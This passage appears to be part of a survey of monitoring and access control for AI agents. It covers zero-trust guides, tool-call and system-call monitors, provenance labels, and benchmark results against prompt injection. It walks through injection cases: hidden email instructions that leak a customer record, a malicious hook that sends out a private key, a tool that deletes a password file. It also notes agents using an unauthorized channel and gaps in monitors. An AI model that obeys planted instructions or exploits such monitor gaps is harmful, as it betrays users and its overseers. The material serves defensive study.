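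Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a more detailed guide on May 27. Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells agents, and the guide also promotes Anthropic's products. The guide has three tiers of protection: Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. According to a summary by the news site ForkLog, even the entry tier calls for a unique cryptographic identity for each running copy of an agent, short-lived tokens and a policy of denying anything the company has not allowed.

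The guide also adopts "least agency", an idea promoted by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit group. Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, and least agency also limits how freely it can act. If an agent needs to look up orders in a database, the company should give it a form with a few fields instead of letting it write any query. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to OWASP's group on agents, praises the guide for separating hard boundaries from soft ones. Software outside the model enforces hard boundaries, while soft ones rely on the model to follow instructions, such as a written instruction to ask before deleting files, which hostile text may override. Only a hard boundary can serve as an access check in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

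The same reviewer doubts that many organizations are ready for this, because most are still in the early stages of zero trust for people and ordinary programs. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, which also criticizes Anthropic's guide over the history of zero trust, calls the guide's security advice competent but objects that the guide names no authors and cites no sources. Sean Connelly, who co-wrote SP 800-207, still recommended the guide.

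Readers of Anthropic's text have mostly admired its question of whether a control makes an attack "impossible, or just tedious". An automated attacker can repeat a tedious step thousands of times with little effort. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* fairly points out that attackers also have to pay to run their models, so making an attack tedious still has some value.

Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, argues that the guide's recommendations fail the test it sets. A thief can use a short-lived bearer token until it expires, so Hardt would have the agent sign each request with a key that never leaves the agent. Writing on the blog of Hellō, an identity company, he favors a protocol called AAuth that works this way. His argument about theft is sound, but signing would not have helped in the case of the sales manager's agent, which would have signed the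 stranger's requests with the right key.

His other criticism matters more for confused deputies. He writes that under the guide's scheme, a company authorizes an agent to use a tool and treats the details of each call as input to check for errors. He thinks the details should be part of the authorization. Permission to use the payments tool is too broad, for example, so the company would instead permit one payment of up to $3,000 to a named supplier before Friday. A hidden instruction to pay anyone else would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it.

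Standards for expressing such permissions are still developing. NIST has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published an analysis of public comments on agent security. OpenAI lists both among the efforts to extend existing frameworks to agents. It also cites a proposal on authenticating and authorizing agents that engineers have submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal is not yet a standard, so companies still have to choose among competing approaches six years after Rose and colleagues called agent authentication an open issue.

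## How are an AI agent's individual actions checked, and how well does it work?

A delegated credential limits what an agent may do, but each tool call must still be checked against those limits. Designers usually put a monitor between the agent and its tools to decide whether each proposed call runs. In NIST's terms, the monitor is the enforcement point and often contains the decision point. Its rules are outside the language model, so hostile text can't change them.

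### One tool call from proposal to log

Suppose an employee asks an agent to email Alice the public parts of a confidential report. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses this task to explain its system, which combines a language for writing an agent's permissions with a program that enforces them. Before the agent starts, the application sets three conditions. The email's body must come from a function that copies the report's public fields, the address must come from the company directory, and the agent gets one attempt. The agent runs the function, looks up Alice and is ready to send.

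1. Proposal: the agent asks to send an email. It refers to the body and the address by handles, which are labels for values that the system has already stored.
2. Argument check: the monitor retrieves the stored values and looks up which earlier call produced each one. The agent therefore can't name the public summary and send the raw report.
3. Policy decision: the monitor checks that the body is classified as public, that the address is the one from the directory, and that both the user's permissions and the application's own limits allow another send.
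4. Execution: the monitor deducts one send from each allowance and then runs the mail tool. A failed attempt still counts, because the email may have gone out anyway.
5. Logging: the monitor stores the result with its classification and origin, so that it can check later calls that use it.

According to *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a log of tool calls can record whether the tool ran, which resource it reached, what changed, and the reason for the monitor's decision. The paper's system also logs refused calls and never rewrites old entries.

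Reviewing a tool once, before installation, can't always replace checking its actions at run time. For example, two versions of a mail tool might have identical code that sends whatever text the model writes, but one comes with instructions to use a fixed template and the other with instructions to copy in a password. The text of the email doesn't exist until the agent is about to send it. Li and colleagues prove that if the evidence at installation looks the same for a safe tool and a leaking one, no reliable reviewer can exempt either from run-time checks.

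### Tool calls and system calls

A monitor at the tool interface checks what the agent declares, which may differ from what happens inside the tool. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is offered as a way to check whether a software patch is well formed. The tool does this, but it also deletes a file of system passwords. The call and its output both look harmless, so a monitor that examines only those two things has no basis for blocking it.

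AgentBouncer therefore checks system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The operating system pauses each relevant request until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. In the example, AgentBouncer blocks the deletion and the tool still finishes checking the patch.

A check's timing matters as well as its location. Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with a system that watches similar events but reacts afterward, by killing the program responsible. In 24 of their 340 test attacks, the damage was complete before the system killed the program. Under the 1975 rule, such a system records accesses but doesn't mediate them.

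*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts its monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent and all its tools run. The monitor receives the same kind of file operation or network request whether the agent calls a tool, types a command or writes its own script. The agent's software needs no changes.

Lower-level checks cover more accesses but reveal less about what each one does. At the tool interface, the monitor may receive the agent's request to refund order 512. At the operating system level, the same action appears as an encrypted connection to some address. AgentBouncer and Kairos both send network traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, but the monitor must still identify a particular request as a refund.

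| Access | Check at the tool interface | Check at the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly deletes a file | Missed | Made before the deletion |
| A script written by the agent opens a file | Covers only the command that starts the script | Covers the opening of the file |
| The agent changes a customer's record in an online service | Covers the named operation and its arguments | Covers a web request that the monitor must decrypt and interpret |
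| The online service passes the record to another company | Missed | Missed |

Hempel and colleagues point out that the two kinds of check are complementary. A company whose agents can only call a few fixed tools might need only the first. An agent that can write and run programs needs the second, because it can do things that no tool's declaration covers.

Even a check at the edge of the machine covers only the channels that pass through it. Kairos assumes there are no other channels, and it lets traffic to the language model's provider through unchecked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorized channel, according to an investigation by the research organization METR.

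### Two permitted actions that leak a customer record

Suppose a company's AI support agent answers customer email. It is allowed to read any customer's record, because any customer might write in, and to email anyone who has written to support that day, because it has to reply to them. A stranger emails a question about opening hours, with a hidden instruction to look up a customer named Dana Ortiz and include her record in the reply.

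| Proposed action | Rule the monitor applies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's message | The agent may read the support mailbox | Allow |
| Read Dana Ortiz's record | The agent may read customer records | Allow |
| Email the stranger | The agent may reply to people who wrote today | Allow |

The monitor checks every access against current permissions and applies each rule correctly, but the stranger still receives Ortiz's record because no rule connects the second action with the third. The monitor's policy doesn't forbid sending one customer's data to someone else.

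Complete mediation guarantees that every action is checked, but not that the policy behind the check is good enough, and Saltzer and Schroeder didn't claim that it would. If the policy doesn't cover two actions that are dangerous together, the system can check each one and still allow both.

Asking a person to approve every email doesn't necessarily help either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes an agent that needs Alice's approval for each message it sends. Alice reads a draft reply and approves it, but her approval covers the next use of the mail tool, whatever the message contains. If the model follows a hidden instruction after she approves and before the reply goes out, the agent sends her private data under that approval. The monitor then blocks the reply she approved because the approval has already been used.

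The remedy is to approve the message's exact recipient and text. Agenra does this and requires a new approval if the message is edited. Dongol shows that even exact approval can leak a little information to an attacker who times the replies, but this leak is much smaller.

The support company could instead let the agent read only the record of the person who wrote in. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) bases its AgentSandbox design on this idea. A permanent agent holds the user's personal data and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it creates a temporary agent, and a filter decides what data the temporary agent needs. A second filter checks everything the temporary agent exchanges with outside services. The system discards the temporary agent when the task ends.

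This would keep Ortiz's record away from the stranger's agent. It works less well when a task requires sending one person's data to another. For example, a courier might write to ask where to deliver Ortiz's parcel, and the agent would need both her record and the courier's address to reply.

### Tracking where data came from

The monitor could also remember that the text of the email came from Ortiz's record. Agenra attaches a label to each stored value, with its sensitivity, its categories and whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the more cautious label:

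(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

The combined value takes the higher of the two sensitivities and the categories of both, and it is trusted only if both sources were. Suppose Ortiz's record is confidential, categorized as personal data and from a trusted source. The stranger's message is public, has no categories and is untrusted. A reply that draws on both is confidential, categorized as personal data and untrusted. A rule that only public data may leave by email would now stop it.

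The same rule would stop the reply to the courier. To allow that reply, the company could write a function that extracts only a delivery address, label the result as suitable for couriers, and require the recipient to be on its list of couriers. The agent can then help the courier but not the stranger. The company has to trust the function to leave out secrets, since relabeling a text doesn't remove them.

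Writing such rules is harder than it looks. Shivakumar and colleagues' original policy for the report task required only that the text emailed to Alice be public, so the agent could have sent her unrelated public text. They then required the email's body to come from the function that selects public fields. An attacker could still have made the agent run that function on the wrong material, and preventing this required another rule.

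Widening a permission can also block a task that was allowed before. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up that permission and can no longer delete B, though it can delete A again. Before a policy change takes effect, Agenra checks that every permitted task will still work. In a set of 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every permitted task working and none of the 30 that broke one. It doesn't check whether a change allows new actions, so it approves raising the limit on sends, which allows a second email to Alice.

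Labels are easiest to keep when the agent passes stored values around unchanged. But a language model often rewrites what it reads, and nobody can reliably trace a particular phrase from its input to its output. Kairos compares the text that leaves the machine with the text that entered, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. PACE also looks for several kinds of re-encoding. Neither would reliably recognize Ortiz's record if the agent paraphrased it. A monitor could treat everything the agent writes after reading her record as confidential, but it would then block or question nearly all of the agent's later work.

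Dongol examines a blunter method called a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an attacker could misuse through hidden instructions. He proves that this prevents additional leaks, whatever the text contains. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction can trigger only one call, that the attacker can't adapt its timing to secrets, and that the agent follows a plan fixed before it reads anything untrusted. Many agents choose each step as they go, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

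The fence suits an agent that only summarizes email for its owner, but the support agent could no longer reply once it opened a message. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refused everything would also be secure by his definition, so somebody has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Holding an action until its effects are clearer

Monitors usually have to allow or refuse an action immediately, even though there may be little evidence of its purpose. Kairos can postpone the decision. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets up a software project for a user by following a guide from the web. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs automatically when someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, but an attacker wrote this one.

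1. Kairos cannot trace the hook to a trusted source, so it saves it only in a temporary copy of Alice's files. The agent keeps working with that copy.
2. The agent saves a version of the code, and the hook runs.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address. The policy refuses.
4. A separate decision maker, called the oracle, reviews the sequence and discards the hook. Alice's real files never contained it.

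The written policy blocks any action that a rule forbids. It allows an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient of an email, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination. All other actions go to the oracle, which can be a person or a language model.

Kairos can also hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply. An email, for example, could be held until the oracle had seen what the agent did next. But the oracle has to decide at once on a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the contents.

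Holding actions causes problems on long tasks because later steps may depend on an action that hasn't happened yet. If the oracle refuses a held action, Kairos cannot erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory and has to tell the agent that the action failed. On one set of open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usefulness when they continued past a single held action and 62% when they continued past two or more.

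### Test results

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. The testers plant hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, then count how often it carries them out and how many of the user's tasks it completes. AgentDyn is a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

AgentBouncer's designers tested it on coding agents. They combined 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or damaging system files, with real software problems and delivered each goal to the agent in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks.

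| System | Test and model | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSandbox | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 44.4%, 4.3% | 83.8%, 82.0% |
| Kairos | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| Kairos | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% |
| AgentBouncer | 340 attacks on coding agents, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.4%, 10.6% | 71.5%, 72.9% |

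The AgentSandbox figures are averages over four groups of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 58.84% without a defense, but this appears to be the average of a neighboring column in their results.

All four systems stopped most of the attacks with little loss of useful work. They can't be ranked from the table because they were tested with different models and attacks. PACE's figure is for the worst group of attacks, while AgentSandbox and Kairos each faced one standard kind of attack. The task column also leaves out work done under attack. On AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it.

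Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. But on one benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded. Li and colleagues report that usefulness fell by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but on a smaller sample of AgentDyn tasks it fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The version of PACE they tested is looser than the one their proofs describe, because it may restore a call that one of its two checks had blocked.

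Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of a step that didn't look harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. A few wrote malicious commands into a settings file. AgentBouncer checks which file a program is about to write to, but not what it will write.

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to coding tasks that otherwise took about a minute. That delay is tolerable for an agent that works unattended, but probably not for one that answers customers in a live chat. Kairos added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each web request, not including time spent waiting for the oracle. The oracle also increased the text the models processed by 17.7% without an attack and 33.6% under attack.

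### What the tests leave out

AgentDojo simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues had to connect Kairos to it through an adapter. Their attack results measure how well Kairos's policy and oracle work, but not whether its virtual machine catches every access. They also note that no existing benchmark includes attacks whose steps are each legitimate. The leak of Ortiz's record is such an attack, so none of these percentages measures how often the systems would stop it.

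A more general worry is that the testers chose most of the attacks in advance. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues note that many earlier defenses, which tried to make the model recognize hostile text, had also reported near-zero attack success. When researchers designed attacks specifically for twelve of these earlier defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

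Narisetty and colleagues compared seven newer defenses that enforce rules outside the model and found that the evidence for them also came mostly from fixed attacks. They then tested one of them, Progent, which checks each tool call against written permissions. With a small open model, Progent cut average attack success on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs. An attack written with knowledge of the defense succeeded 2.6% of the time, slightly less often than the standard attacks. This may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defense, and they do not claim that Progent would withstand a better one.

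Kairos and PACE have each been tested against attackers who adapt. Kairos let through 8.8% of attacks from an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent. A limited search for ways around PACE failed on all 30 targets, while the same search succeeded on 21 of them without PACE. With only 30 targets, the search's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

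Results also depend on who runs the test. Progent's designers reported 1.0% attack success on AgentDojo, but Hempel and colleagues measured 11.5% with a different model. They also found that CaMeL, another defense, let through almost no attacks but completed only 38% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL's designers had reported 77% task completion, even under attack. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own system more carefully than a rival's, so independent tests like the one in June deserve more weight than their size suggests.

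A low attack success rate may also offer little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, when its own training was the main defense. Attacks on it as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A fixed rule that forbids an action should hold on the hundredth attempt as well as the first, so there is good reason to use such rules wherever somebody can write them.

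### AgentBouncer's stored decisions

AgentBouncer departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's advice by storing its decisions. A single coding task produced about 28,000 requests to the operating system. Preset rules settled 96.7% of them, including requests to run standard system programs. AgentBouncer sends the rest to a language model, which takes about 3.3 seconds each time. AgentBouncer then stores the answer and reuses it if the agent makes the same request again. The model can also extend an approval from one file to everything in the same folder.

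The model made only about eight decisions per task, while stored answers covered more than 900 others. Asking the model to make those too would have made the system unusable, because it would have taken about 50 minutes on a task that takes the agent one minute.

AgentBouncer discards all stored decisions when the task ends, so an approval for one task can't carry over to another. This removes much, but not all, of the danger of stale decisions. If the model allows the agent to run a script and an attacker then overwrites it, AgentBouncer will allow the new version to run because it has a stored approval for that file. The script would still need permission for each new file or connection, which limits the harm.

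AgentBouncer could probably avoid the problem by deleting stored decisions about a file whenever a program changes it. It already intercepts those writes, so it has the necessary information. This would be much like the 1975 remedy of clearing the shadow registers.

Extending an approval to a whole folder causes a different problem, because it covers files that nobody has judged. In one test, the model allowed a search command to read a harmless file about the computer's processors and extended the approval to the whole system information folder. A malicious tool later read a system setting there without a new decision. This gap in coverage resembles the 1975 problem of the shared vault. Such gaps contributed to two of the 340 attacks, and in the case Joos and Pradel describe, the setting wasn't very sensitive.

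### Language models as policy decision points

Using a language model to judge requests raises a more basic problem than storing decisions does. AgentBouncer uses its model to judge whether an action is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. Both checks are sensible, but they don't quite establish whether anyone has authorized the action. The model may allow an action that looks safe even if its purpose is unclear. In effect, it estimates what the user would probably accept instead of looking up a recorded permission.

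The model can also be fooled by the text it reads. AgentBouncer hides tool output from the model but still shows it the task description, where an attacker may have planted a justification for a harmful action. Attacks that planted one succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice as often as other attacks.

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the whole policy decision point in NIST's architecture. One model acts as the policy engine and queries up to eight others. The three that examine identity, certificates and threats can each veto a request. If none does, the rest rate factors such as the device's condition, and the system combines the ratings into a trust score. Each model receives the relevant written policies along with the request.

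In tests on a set of access scenarios, Agentic-ZTA made the right decision 95.0% of the time. That accuracy would be good for advising a human administrator, but it is poor for a system that controls access itself. If the same rate applied to the human resources clerk who sends 200 requests a day, the system would get ten wrong each day. Ordinary requests may be easier than the test scenarios, so the real number could be lower. Roy and colleagues also report a precision of 93.9%. If they count an approval as a positive result, about 6 in every 100 approvals should have been refusals.

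Written rules can be wrong too, but an administrator can read them, find the mistake and correct it. Roy and colleagues set their models to always give the same answer to the same input, which helps with audits but doesn't let anyone verify how the models will treat a request that nobody has tried. A reference monitor has to be small enough to verify, and a group of nine language models is far too large.

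They argue that the vetoes prevent a single compromised model from granting access. This is plausible for the models that give advice, but less plausible for the policy engine, because it chooses which other models to consult and issues the final decision.

Designers use language models to check actions despite these weaknesses because strict rules alone keep agents from completing most of their tasks. When Joos and Pradel removed the model from AgentBouncer and denied everything the preset rules didn't cover, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks. Kairos completed 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when it refused everything its policy couldn't approve, half as many as with the oracle, and attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate either way.

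Kairos probably has the best compromise so far. In ordinary use, its written policy approved 83% of actions without consulting the oracle, a model that judges the actions the policy defers. The oracle can't overrule the policy's refusals, and Kairos refuses an action if the oracle's answer is missing or unreadable. But Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos without any outright refusal rules, because such rules would have blocked known attacks by design. In those tests, the oracle could therefore approve anything the policy deferred. The adaptive attacker's remaining successes came mostly when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document.
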